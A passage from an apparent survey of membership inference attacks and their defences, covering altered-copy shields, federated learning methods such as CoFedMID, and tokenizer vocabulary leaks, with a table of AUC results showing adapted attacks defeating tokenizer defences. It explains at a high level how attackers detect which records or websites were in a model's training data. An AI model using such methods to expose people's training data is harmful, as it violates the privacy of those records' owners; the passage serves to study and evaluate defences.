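The paper does not propose shields as a privacy defence, with good reason. An attacker can still detect that the altered copies were in the training data, with an AUC of 0.69 on images. A hospital would add altered copies of a patient's scan only if it had the scan, so detecting the copies would reveal as much as detecting the original. Shields also protect only the records someone chose to shield, and they fail for language models. After researchers fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on news articles, an attacker could tell whether the exact article had been included, with an AUC of 0.75, even when near-copies were always present.

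### Shared training and tokenizers

In federated learning, the attacker can watch the shared model change over many rounds. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *United We Defend* that when only some participants defended themselves, the defended participants' records became harder to tell apart from outsiders' records but easier to tell apart from those of undefended participants.

In CoFedMID, participants form a group in which each member trains on only some of the classes in each round, while the group together covers all of them. Members also add noise to their updates that cancels out when the server combines them, so it doesn't harm the shared model. Bai and colleagues, who developed the method, report that it greatly weakened seven attacks that track the model over time, with a small loss of accuracy. The noise gives no protection against someone who sees only the combined model,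 so against such an attacker the defence depends on limiting how often the model trains on each record. The method also requires every member of the group to be honest.

The defences for tokenizers are the clearest example of what happens when a different team adapts the attack. A tokenizer builds its vocabulary from strings that occur often enough in its training text. Suppose a string needs 1,000 occurrences to become a token, and a rare drug name occurs 300 times on one medical site and 800 times elsewhere on the web. The name is in the vocabulary only if that site was in the training text. Tong and colleagues, who discovered this leak, proposed removing tokens with low counts and randomising the order in which the tokenizer builds its vocabulary. They tested both defences against fixed attacks.

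In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, Jain, Upman and Gowda re-tested both and two other defences, using attacks they adapted to each. The AUC figures are for vocabularies of 200,000 tokens, about the size current products use, except where the table gives another size.

| Defence | AUC before adapting | AUC of the best adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the most revealing tokens | 0.548 | 0.694 |
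| Remove tokens with counts below 64 | 0.609 | 0.761 |
| Remove tokens with counts below 256 | not given | 0.591 |
| Randomise the building order | not given | 0.710–0.712 |
| Limit what each site contributes | 0.523 (12,000 tokens) | 0.725 |

Randomising the order fails because the leak comes from which tokens exist. Removing rare tokens leaves a different trace, because text that used them now breaks into more pieces, which the attacker can measure. The strictest count limit came closest to working, but it removed about 115,000 tokens. Limiting each site's contribution looked almost perfect with a small vocabulary but failed at a realistic size. Jain and colleagues did not test training the tokenizer with differential privacy, which would add noise to the counts used to build the vocabulary and so limit what any later attack could learn from it.
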